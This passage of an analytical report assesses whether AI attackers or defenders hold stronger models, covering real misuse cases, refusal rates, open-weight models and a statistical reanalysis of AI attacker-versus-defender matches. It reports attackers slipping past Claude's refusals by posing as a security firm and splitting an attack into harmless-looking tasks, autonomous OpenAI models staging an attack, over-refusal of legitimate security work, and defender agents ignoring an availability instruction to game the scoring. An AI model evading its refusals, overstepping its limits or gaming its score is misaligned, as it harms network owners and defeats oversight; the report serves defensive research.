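The hospital example assumed that criminals had model Y while the hospital still relied on X. In one case, this raised the attack success rate from 45% to 76%. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether real attackers have this lead. Many attackers use the same commercial models that defenders buy, and some selected defenders have had stronger ones. But attackers can download models that no company controls, and many of their targets may have no AI defending them.

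### Attackers on commercial models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data.

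Anthropic's investigators then used Claude extensively to analyze the evidence. The attackers and the investigators therefore both used Claude, but this was very different from a test that sets a model against itself, because the investigators were studying an attack on other people's networks. The 30 targets had to protect themselves with whatever they already had.

Other attackers have used Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. Most wanted help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop malware or other tools. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. An attacker agent in a cyber range does both by itself, so it resembles the espionage group more than the typical banned user.

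The attackers Anthropic has reported on generally didn't have the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In all the cyber cases, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or on Fable, its line of equally capable models with stronger safeguards. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never got access to the model.

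Some attackers used their victims' access to Claude. This gave them the same product the victims had bought, and the victims paid for the attackers' use. An API key is a password that lets a customer's software use a paid model, and criminals steal and resell these keys. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals took a key during a break-in and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations.

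Attackers may not need the strongest model. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, gave people eight hours and a 2025 chatbot to solve hacking puzzles, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, though nobody was defending the targets.

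Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use Claude. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September report gave no overall figures for misuse. We know from these cases that serious attackers use commercial models, but not what share of attackers do.

### Models that defenders got first

Since April 2026, AI companies have given selected defenders access to some models before releasing anything comparable to the public. Anthropic began with Claude Mythos Preview in early April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners, though Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported about 40 organizations at the time. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power,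 water and healthcare.

The first partners' model, Mythos Preview, was well ahead of the best public model in raw ability for less than a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and on May 7 Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that it had performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in recent tests of finding and exploiting flaws.

OpenAI gave defenders a different kind of advantage. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also had extra training in finding and exploiting flaws.

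| Restricted model | Date in 2026 | First users | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April | About 50 organizations | GPT-5.5 from late April, nearly as capable |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5, with more refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10 | Approved people and organizations | GPT-5.6 Sol, with more refusals |

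The US government may get models earlier still. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with AI companies before the companies release their most advanced models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the framework as giving the government up to 30 days of access before public release. More precisely, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Pillsbury's summary, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order therefore allows the government to get a model first, then selected partners, then the public.

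A head start for the government serves offense as well as defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and that agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The framework also doesn't guarantee anyone a lead, because the order rules out mandatory licensing and companies can decline to take part.

Governments can also interrupt defenders' access. In June 2026, a US export control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Foreign defenders had already waited longer for Mythos Preview. PPC Land reports that on June 1 the European Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos, nearly two months after the first partners got it.

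Few defenders have benefited directly. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the 200 Glasswing partners would make up 0.2% of that group.

The indirect benefit could be much larger, because many partners write software that other organizations use. When a partner fixes a flaw, a hospital that installs the fix is safer even if it has never used Mythos. In the earlier formula, this lowers *r*, the effect of the arena, and leaves the hospital's defense skill *d* unchanged. A contest that gives Mythos to the defender agent but keeps the flawed software would not measure this benefit.

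### Refusals and filters

Even when an attacker and a defender use the same commercial model, it may not help them equally. Companies train their models to refuse some requests. They also add misuse filters, which are separate systems that block requests that look dangerous. Companies design both mainly to stop attackers, but much of a defender's work looks like an attack.

OpenAI illustrates this with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw, which a defender might need to test a fix. By default, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or refused, offering to write a version scanner or rules for searching logs. It wrote the exploit for a vetted defender. The default answer is nearly useless to an attacker, but it helps a defender look for signs of an attack, though not test the fix.

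OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. Daybreak is OpenAI's access program for defenders. Its Blue tier removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and its Red tier gives access to the specialized cyber models.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
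|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters from Sol raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals on these requests came from the model's own training. OpenAI designed this test and offers the product that did best on it. All the requests are for the kind of work attackers do, though defenders sometimes need it too. OpenAI did not publish a completion rate for ordinary defensive work such as reviewing code or reading logs, so the figures can't show how much more often the model refuses one role than the other.

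An outside test found fewer refusals in an older model, GPT-5.4. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security testing in two or three of every five runs. The model also kept breaking off a longer testing procedure that Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro could carry out. The researchers could score all six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, when the task was only to judge whether a piece of code contained a flaw, which is closer to a defender's job. But the researchers work for a company that makes rival attack and defense models, and they argue that security teams need such specialized models, so they have a commercial interest in finding that general-purpose models refuse too much.

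An attacker may be able to get around refusals. The espionage group told Claude that its operators worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. The group also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Attackers can also try again. If a model refuses half the time, five independent attempts give a 97% chance that it complies at least once, unless the company bans the account first. An honest defender whose request is refused during an attack may not have time to work around the refusal.

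Refusals can distort a same-model test. Suppose, as an invented example, that without refusals an attacker agent breaks into 40% of networks with a defender agent and 80% of those without one. Suppose also that the model refuses to attack in half of all runs and refuses to defend in a tenth of them, which leaves the network undefended in that tenth.

| Who faces refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|
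| Neither side | 40% |
| Both sides | 22% |
| Only the defender | 44% |

In a test that leaves refusals in place for both agents, the attacker would succeed 22% of the time. That is a fair measure of the product as an ordinary customer gets it. But an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards succeeds 44% of the time, more than if the model had no safeguards.

A test of underlying ability has to remove refusals for both roles, which is harder than switching off a filter, as the figures for Sol show. Using GPT-5.6-Cyber instead would remove most refusals but also change the skills being tested. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark but did worse at finding flaws and writing reports on them.

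Refusal rates also depend heavily on the task. Sol with Blue access refused 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests, yet it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of another benchmark, which requires the agent to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Researchers running a contest would therefore have to count refusals in their own arena and report them separately from failed attacks, because counting refusals as failures would make the defense look stronger than it is.

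Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2. If an attacker used Fable and a defender used Mythos, both would have a model with the same underlying ability, but Fable's safeguards would give the attacker much less access to it. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, 76.3% and 89.6%, but none for Fable 5.2, so the size of that difference is unknown.

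### Models that anyone can download

A company can't enforce its safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers. It can train an open-weight model to refuse to help with attacks, but anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to comply. The company also can't see what people ask the model to do or ban them for it.

Attackers have used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used them against Asian organizations. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write malware. That doesn't prove that AI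 caused the increase, but it does suggest that attackers can find a model useful even if it isn't the best one.

People disagree about how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said handled advanced coding and security tasks almost as well as the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026).

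Independent testing produced less favorable results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. It is probably some months behind, though nobody can calculate an exact figure from three successes in 13 scenarios.

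Z.ai also gave defenders a head start by releasing GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners at first. The model was openly available by late October, so the head start lasted at most about eleven weeks. Once a model is open, defenders can also use it without refusals, which may matter more to some of them than having the strongest model.

In July 2026, for example, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had used GLM 5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to contain an attack by OpenAI models acting autonomously, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. An opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), blames the safeguards on American models for failing the defender. The complaint wasn't unique to Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders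 a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

In this real incident, the attacker and defender used different models, and the defender's was apparently weaker. But it was a single incident, people took part in the defense, and nobody repeated it with a different model defending. It is better evidence that defenders sometimes choose a model for its willingness to help than that GLM 5.2 is good at defense.

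### Which pairings look common

When both sides use AI, they probably most often use generally available models of similar strength. Attackers have been using Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and DeepSeek, and nearly any defender can get the same models. Testing a model against itself with refusals removed is a reasonable approximation, since the attackers who get far have usually found a way past the safeguards. But one side may have a stronger model, such as Opus against Haiku.

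Attacks on organizations with no defender agent may be even more common. The Russia-linked spies in Anthropic's September report had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Those agents were competing with detection rules that people had written in advance. The nearest equivalent in a cyber range is a run without a defender agent, preferably with ordinary security software installed. Organizations that are slow to approve other security changes are probably also slow to adopt AI defense, but this is a guess, and adoption figures would be more useful.

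Defenders with a clearly stronger model than their attackers are probably the smallest group, though the group may be growing. Security teams can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification program, whereas Mythos Preview was first available to about 50 partners.

The biggest gap in the data is that few people can see both sides of the same attack. An AI company may know which of its models an attacker used, but it usually won't know what the victim used for defense. The victim knows its own defenses but may never learn which model the attacker used. If the attacker used a downloaded model, no AI company will have a record of it either.

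## What 23 matches between identical teams showed

After a real attack, the AI company and the victim usually each have only some of the evidence. Researchers who run both sides of a contest can read all the logs. *Cybersecurity AI* draws on the logs of 46 attacker agents and 46 defender agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and the platform that hosted the matches closed that June, so the results come from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

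### What the agents managed to do

The researchers scored the agents by reading the logs. They credited an attacker agent with initial access if it got a command line, a logged-in session or the ability to run its own code on the opponent's machine. They credited a defender agent with patching if it fixed at least one flaw, even if its opponent was exploiting a different one.

Attackers gained initial access in 13 of 46 attempts (28.3%). Six of them stole the flag that an ordinary user can read, and one of those six also got the administrator's flag. That agent logged in anonymously to a file server, downloaded a record of commands typed on the machine, and found a database password in it that also worked for remote login. The agent then found that a copy of Python ran with administrator rights, and used it to read the second flag.

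Defender agents found a flaw on 28 machines and patched at least one on 25 (54.3%). If attackers and defenders had the same chance of success, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time (*p* = 0.019).

But a patch can break the service it is supposed to protect. When the researchers also required full availability, the number of successful defenders fell from 25 to 11 (23.9%). When they also required that nobody had broken in, it fell to 7 (15.2%). Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3% (*p* = 0.81 and 0.21).

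### How the definition of defense changes the result

| What counts as a successful defense | Successes out of 46 |
|---|---|
| No break-in | 33 (71.7%) |
| Found a flaw | 28 (60.9%) |
| Patched a flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| No break-in, full availability | 18 (39.1%) |
| Patched a flaw, full availability | 11 (23.9%) |
| Patched a flaw, full availability, no break-in | 7 (15.2%) |

The 39.1% comes from a recount of the published match results and is not the study's own figure. The attack rate is 28.3% throughout, so the same 23 matches can make defense look either much easier or somewhat harder than attack.

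On 11 machines, no attacker broke in and the service never lost a point, but the defender agent didn't patch anything. The strictest measure requires a patch, so it counts all 11 as failed defenses, even though a machine's owner would want this outcome. Attackers did break into four of the machines that count as successes for patching with full availability.

The availability requirement is also severe, because losing even one of the 200 points counts as failure. Gordon's *Battlegrounds*, a guide to the game, explains that defenders may lose points if an automatic check arrives while a service is restarting. The game's designers intended this to reward players who rarely restart anything, but installing a patch often involves a brief restart. Five of the patched machines scored between 167 and 175. Counting those as available would raise the success rate from 23.9% to 34.8%, moving it from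 below the attack rate to above it.

Some of the lost points do come from bad defending. The researchers report that defender agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login. Patched machines lost availability points more often than unpatched ones (14 of 25 versus 7 of 21), though the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers call the results under the stricter definitions "near-parity", which is too strong. For patching with full availability, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point advantage for defense to a 22-point advantage for attack. With 46 agents in each role and an attack rate of 28%, a test like this has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true defense rate is at least about 57% or at most about 7%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later summarized the study accurately as finding "no statistical offensive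 advantage", but that doesn't mean the two roles are equally hard.

The one significant result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers treated all the agents' results as independent. They called this a conservative choice, but the two attackers in a match face identical machines, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In four matches both attackers got in, about twice the number expected if their results were unrelated. The defenders' results cluster in the same way, so the 46 attempts provide less information than 46 independent ones would.

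One way to allow for this is to subtract break-ins from patches in each match and treat the 23 differences as the data. They add up to 12 in favor of patching. If the sign of each difference were random, a total at least that far from zero would occur about 5% of the time. The defenders' lead in patching is therefore of borderline statistical significance, and patching may not be the right measure.

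### Why a failed attack may not be a successful defense

Nobody broke into 33 of the machines, but the defender agents may not deserve credit for all of them. According to the study, the attacker agent may instead have missed the flaw, tried to exploit it incorrectly or done very little. Hack The Box, the company that ran the platform, did not provide a list of each machine's flaws, so the researchers sometimes couldn't tell why an attack had failed.

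The match results suggest that defenders were responsible for only some of the failed attacks. Of the 33 machines, 16 had no patch. In seven matches neither defender agent found any flaw, yet 13 of the 14 attacks in those matches failed. A defender can stop an intruder without a patch, for example by cutting off its connection, so defenders may have protected some of these machines. But Sonnet 4 probably couldn't have broken into most of them in 15 minutes even without a defender.

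*ACEA*, which tests attacks on chatbots, shows that a raw defense rate can be misleading. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defense had a perfect record without blocking anything, because the chatbot refused all thirty attacks by itself. To avoid crediting the defense for the chatbot's refusals, the platform records whether the defense, the chatbot or neither stopped each attack. When the defense blocks an attack, the platform still runs it on the chatbot and scores the reply without delivering it, which shows whether the attack would have worked.

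In a network contest, the equivalent is to send the attacker agent against the same machine with no defender. With defenders present, 28.3% of attacks succeeded. If attackers would have broken into 30% of undefended machines, the defender agents prevented almost nothing. If the undefended rate would have been 90%, they prevented more than two thirds of the break-ins. The 23 matches are consistent with either possibility because the researchers ran no undefended matches. The later cyber-range study did include them.

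A successful attack is much easier to verify than a successful defense, because a stolen flag proves that the attacker got in. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, write that defensive success is "not self-certifying". Their example is a file server that lets visitors read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs to find only one part of the program with this flaw, while a defender has to fix every part that has it and keep downloads working.

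Their benchmark contains 250 programs with planted flaws. The agent doesn't know what the flaws are or how many places need fixing. A patch passes only if it stops the attacks the researchers prepared and keeps the program's existing functions working. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the time on a single attempt. In the 23 matches, the researchers judged patches mainly from the agents' logs, so some of the 25 successes may have fixed only part of a flaw.

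### Whether patched machines were safer

*Cybersecurity AI* doesn't report how often attackers broke into patched and unpatched machines, but the rates can be calculated from its match results. In this reanalysis, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). The difference is well within chance (*p* = 0.74), and there is no sign that patching made a machine safer.

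Patches may still work despite these results. A defender may have patched a flaw only after the break-in, and the results table doesn't give the times. A defender may also have fixed one flaw while the attacker used another. And when a flaw is obvious, the defender is probably more likely to patch it and the attacker is probably more likely to find it.

Grouping the matches by how many of the two defender agents patched something helps with this last problem.

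| Defenders that patched a flaw | Matches | Break-ins, patched machines | Break-ins, unpatched machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 4 of 18 | none in this group |
| One | 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Neither | 7 | none in this group | 1 of 14 |
| All matches | 23 | 8 of 25 | 5 of 21 |

Unpatched machines look safe overall mainly because of the seven matches in which neither defender patched anything. Attackers rarely got into those machines, which were probably hard for the model both to break into and to patch. In the seven matches where only one defender patched a flaw, the patched and unpatched machines started out identical, and attackers broke into four of the seven in each group. This is the fairest comparison available, and it shows no benefit from patching, but seven pairs are far too few to rule one out.

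The logs from one match, on a machine called Opera, show one patch working and another arriving too late. Team 1's defender agent switched off a debugging mode that let outsiders run commands, repaired the template flaw described earlier, and stopped a web page from running whatever function a visitor named. It then saw in the web server's logs that someone's attempts were now failing. According to the researchers, Team 2's attacker agent tried all three flaws and failed because of the patches.

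On the other machine, Team 2's defender agent fixed the template flaw only after Team 1's attacker agent had used it. The service stayed up throughout. The study therefore counts both a successful attack on that machine and a successful patch with full availability.

Even the break-in is a little uncertain. In the study's log excerpt, the attacker agent reads files through the flaw but gets errors when it tries to run commands. It may have got further afterwards, since reading files alone doesn't seem to meet the study's definition of initial access.

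Both defender agents patched something in each of the two matches on Opera, but in the second match neither attacker got in. Results also differed on a machine called Juggler, where one attacker succeeded in the first match and none did in the second. The same model can get different results on the same machine, which is another reason not to read much into a handful of break-ins.

### Whether the two teams were really identical

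Identical teams should each win about half of the matches that have a winner, but Team 2 won 9 of 11. This could be luck, since a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, but what decided those matches is worth checking.

Availability decided ten of the eleven wins. The study attributes three wins to captured flags, but in two of those both teams captured one flag and the winner had more availability points. The teams' availability scores differed in 12 of the 23 matches, and Team 2 had the higher score in 11 of those 12. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.006). That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because searching through enough columns of results will usually turn up a lopsided one. Still, the split suggests that the two teams weren't playing under quite the same conditions.

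Team 1's agents ran for longer in 16 of the 20 matches with times for both teams, typically by about 50 seconds, and they processed 36% more input text. Perhaps somebody usually started Team 1 first, though this is a guess. Extra time would have given its attackers more chances to get in, and they did succeed more often than Team 2's, 8 times against 5. It would also have given its defenders more chances to break something. Randomizing or alternating the order of the agents would have made such a problem easier to detect, but the researchers acknowledge that they did neither.

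Team 2's defender agents patched a flaw with full availability in 7 of 23 matches, and Team 1's did so in 4. That is a gap of 13 percentage points between supposedly identical teams, while the gap under study, between attack and this kind of defense, is only 4 points. An uneven record between teams doesn't by itself bias a comparison between roles, but it matters here because the defenders' clear lead disappears when only patches with full availability count.

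Human help may also have biased the comparison. People steered attacker agents around the fault in the harness and redirected defender agents that were working on the wrong things. The study doesn't report how often people intervened for each role or team. If one side got more useful advice than the other, the results partly reflect that difference.

The researchers also have a commercial connection to the harness, CAI. Two of the seven authors, including the first, list its developer, Alias Robotics, as an affiliation, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt CAI. CAI also runs attacker agents, so the company has no obvious reason to want defense to win. But it does benefit if readers conclude that AI defense can keep up with AI attacks as long as defenders adopt the right software.

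Nobody can now repeat the matches on the original platform. Hack The Box announced in *Battlegrounds is being retired on HTB Labs* that the platform would close on June 25, 2025, which is why the study has only 23 matches. In December 2025, Hack The Box launched a separate cyber range for testing AI agents. Cost would not be much of an obstacle to a larger study, since the recorded model cost for all 23 matches was $194.

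### Whether language models are built to defend

*Cybersecurity AI* offers an explanation for the defenders' higher patching rate. Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, which works out how each part of a text relates to the others. The paper argues that this makes such models better at recognizing patterns than at creating new things. Defenders can recognize familiar flaws, it argues, but attackers need unusual ideas, which fine-tuning removes from a model. A later version of the paper states this more boldly as "Architecture favors defense", although it reports the same 23 matches.

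The matches can't test that claim, because every agent in both roles ran on the same transformer. The defenders' lead also has an obvious alternative explanation, since only they had administrator access, which let them read the website's source code. If the attackers had also had the source code, that lead might have disappeared without any change to the model.

The division between recognizing and creating doesn't fit the two jobs well either. A defender has to write a patch that works, which is a creative task in the paper's sense, and an attacker has to recognize a flaw before exploiting it. The paper supports its claim about fine-tuning by citing research on models that train on text generated by other models, which is a different process. Mythos Preview was also far better than Opus 4.6 at attacking Firefox, and since both are presumably transformers, this suggests that the transformer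 design doesn't limit models' ability to attack for long.

The paper's main example is SQL injection, a common flaw that lets a visitor run commands on a website's database. It reports that defender agents detected this flaw in all four cases and that the attackers failed each time. Four cases are very little evidence, and they may all come from one machine. The paper's appendix lists SQL injection attacks for two matches on a machine called Circus, where all four defender agents found a flaw and no attacker got in. It also lists them for a match on a machine called Police, where neither defender agent found any flaw. Counting that match would lower the detection rate to four out of six.

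Other experiments give little support to the idea that language models are especially precise at recognizing flaws. Dahiya and colleagues tested whether models could tell flawed code from safe code. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 71 of 78 flawed samples but raised false alarms on 26 of 72 safe ones. Sonnet 4.6 caught 72 flawed samples and raised 31 false alarms. Even allowing for the researchers' commercial interest, these results suggest that a defender who acted on every warning would waste a great deal of time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) reaches roughly the opposite conclusion, that agents do better at small generative tasks than at large analytic ones.

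*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against the architectural explanation. The study collected 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, then asked agents to exploit each one and, separately, to patch it. For both tasks, agents were given a description of the flaw, access to the code and up to three attempts. The study ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two harnesses.

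| Harness for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom harness, extended reasoning on | 67.5% | 60.0% |

In Claude Code the model looks much better at defense, and in the custom harness it looks slightly better at attack. The reasoning setting may account for some of the difference, but the architecture can't, because it was the same in both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files help an agent write patches but may not help it write exploits.

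## What happens when only the defender's model changes

Zhang and colleagues kept the model and changed the harness. The reverse experiment is to keep the harness and the attacker and change only the defender's model. If it matters that both sides run on the same model, the result should change. In the earlier formula, the attacker's skill *a* and the arena's effect *r* stay the same, so a defender with a lower *d* should let more attacks through.

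Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published this experiment in April 2026. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defender agents ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini. Alias Robotics' *Presenting alias2-mini* describes alias2-mini as a compact model that customers run on their own computers. It is a far weaker attacker than Opus. It captured none of the 164 flags on the eight undefended networks and only 1 of 27 on a separate practice network, where Opus captured 14. Yet Alias Robotics' *The intelligence behind automated security* reports that it solved 49% of the Cybench puzzles within three attempts. It evidently has a fair amount of hacking knowledge but can't carry an attack through a whole network.

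As a defender, alias2-mini appeared to do just as well as Opus on three of the four networks tested, but it failed badly on the fourth.

### Equal scores on two simple networks

The simplest tests used two networks from MHBench, an open-source cyber range. The small one has two web servers and four databases. The large one has ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases. Each machine holds one flag, and the attacker had 60 minutes.

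The researchers tried guarding a single machine, putting a separate agent on every machine, and giving one agent administrator access to all of them. The last two arrangements produced the same scores, so the table combines them.

| Machines guarded | Flags captured, Opus 4.6 defending | Flags captured, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| Small network: none | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Small network: one web server | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
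| Small network: all | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Large network: none | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Large network: one web server | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Large network: one database | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Large network: one employee's computer | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Large network: all | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's summary says that the two defenders had identical results under every arrangement, but the detailed results contain one exception. When the defender guarded one computer, the attacker captured 21 flags against Opus and 20 against the other model. This difference is too small to matter for comparing the models. Even with nobody defending, the attacker captured only 20 flags, and Opus presumably didn't help it, so the extra flag is probably luck.

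The timings vary much more. With no defender on the large network, the attacker captured its first flag after 22 minutes. With Opus defending one database it took 26 minutes, and with alias2-mini defending the same database it took 51. But the attacker never reached any of the databases in these runs, so the defender is unlikely to have caused the delay. The same attacker can apparently take twice as long from one run to the next.

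Guarding one machine did little because the attacker could go around it. On the small network, the second web server had the same flaw as the guarded one, and the attacker used it to reach all four databases. On the large network, nine other web servers had the same flaw.

The paper's defense percentages overstate the defenders' effect. The paper credits the agents guarding one database with protecting 33% of the flags, but the attacker captured 20 flags with or without them. It also missed the other ten in the undefended run, because it never found the way into the databases. Compared with that run, guarding a database saved no flags and guarding a web server saved two. The paper also says that defenders cut attacker success to "0–55%", but with one guarded machine the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags.

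### Why the two defenders tied

With every machine guarded, both defenders reduced the attacker from 20 flags to none on the large network. They did this by setting the machines' firewalls to reject incoming traffic by default. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, this made every server unreachable. A web server is useless to its owner if nobody can reach it.

The researchers told the defender agents that keeping the services running was critical but scored only captured flags, so ignoring this instruction did not hurt the agents' scores. Even the two flags saved by guarding one web server were saved by the same mistake. The agent blocked all traffic before adding any exceptions, which locked out both itself and the attacker.

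In the 23 matches, the defenders' lead disappeared once they also had to keep the service running. Here, the perfect defense of the large network would probably have counted as a failure for both models if they had also had to keep it available. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* gives a team 13 points for each minute its service works properly and deducts 5 for each minute it is down. Over a 20-minute match, a service that is always down scores 360 points less than one that always works, while an opponent who captures both of the machine's flags earns 300. On points alone, making the service unreachable would therefore be worse for a team than a complete break-in. The rules also forbid blocking all incoming connections.

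Blocking all traffic doesn't take much skill when an agent has administrator access. One Opus agent did it for all thirty machines at a model cost of $1.31. Speed didn't matter much either, since alias2-mini secured its machines in three to five minutes and Opus in four to fifteen, while an attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture a flag from undefended machines.

The tie shows that both models could do something easy that the scoring rewarded. The score would still have been zero to zero if Opus were much better at the harder job of stopping an attacker while keeping the servers running, so the tie doesn't show that the two models are equally good at defense.

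Some researchers restrict what a defender agent can do. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) warn in *BlueSTAR* that letting a language model act without constraints can create significant operational risk. Their system uses fixed rules to respond to familiar threats and a language model for threats the rules don't cover. Testing alias2-mini and Opus under similar restrictions would give a better comparison, as long as the restrictions still left them difficult decisions.

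The small number of runs is also a problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report only one result for each defender in each arrangement. One firewall policy can protect all thirty machines at once, so the thirty flags behind a result of 0 out of 30 are far from independent trials.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) shows why a defense should be tested more than once. The researchers ran 18 trials of an attack on a small company network, with defender agents that could request only actions on an approved list. The agents contained the attack in 13 trials. In four they sent a report that the system rejected as invalid, and in one they decided not to act. Someone who ran only one of these trials would have had a 28% chance of seeing the defense fail.

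Attackers' success rates also vary by model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study that ran the same attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates from 25% to 85%. The survey concludes that single runs are unreliable for comparing agents.

### A harder network

The enterprise range, provided by the company CYBER RANGES, was more difficult. It represents a technology company with about 20 machines spread over seven parts of its network, including workstations, mail servers and monitoring tools.

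The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker got only a login for its own machine and the addresses of the outward-facing part of the network.

Without a defender, the attacker got through the network by finding reused or factory-default passwords, and it needed no software flaws. The defender's most important job was therefore to find and change those passwords.

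| Defender | Machines taken over | Length of session |
|---|---|---|
| None, first session | 6 of 13 | 5 h 4 min |
| None, second session | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |

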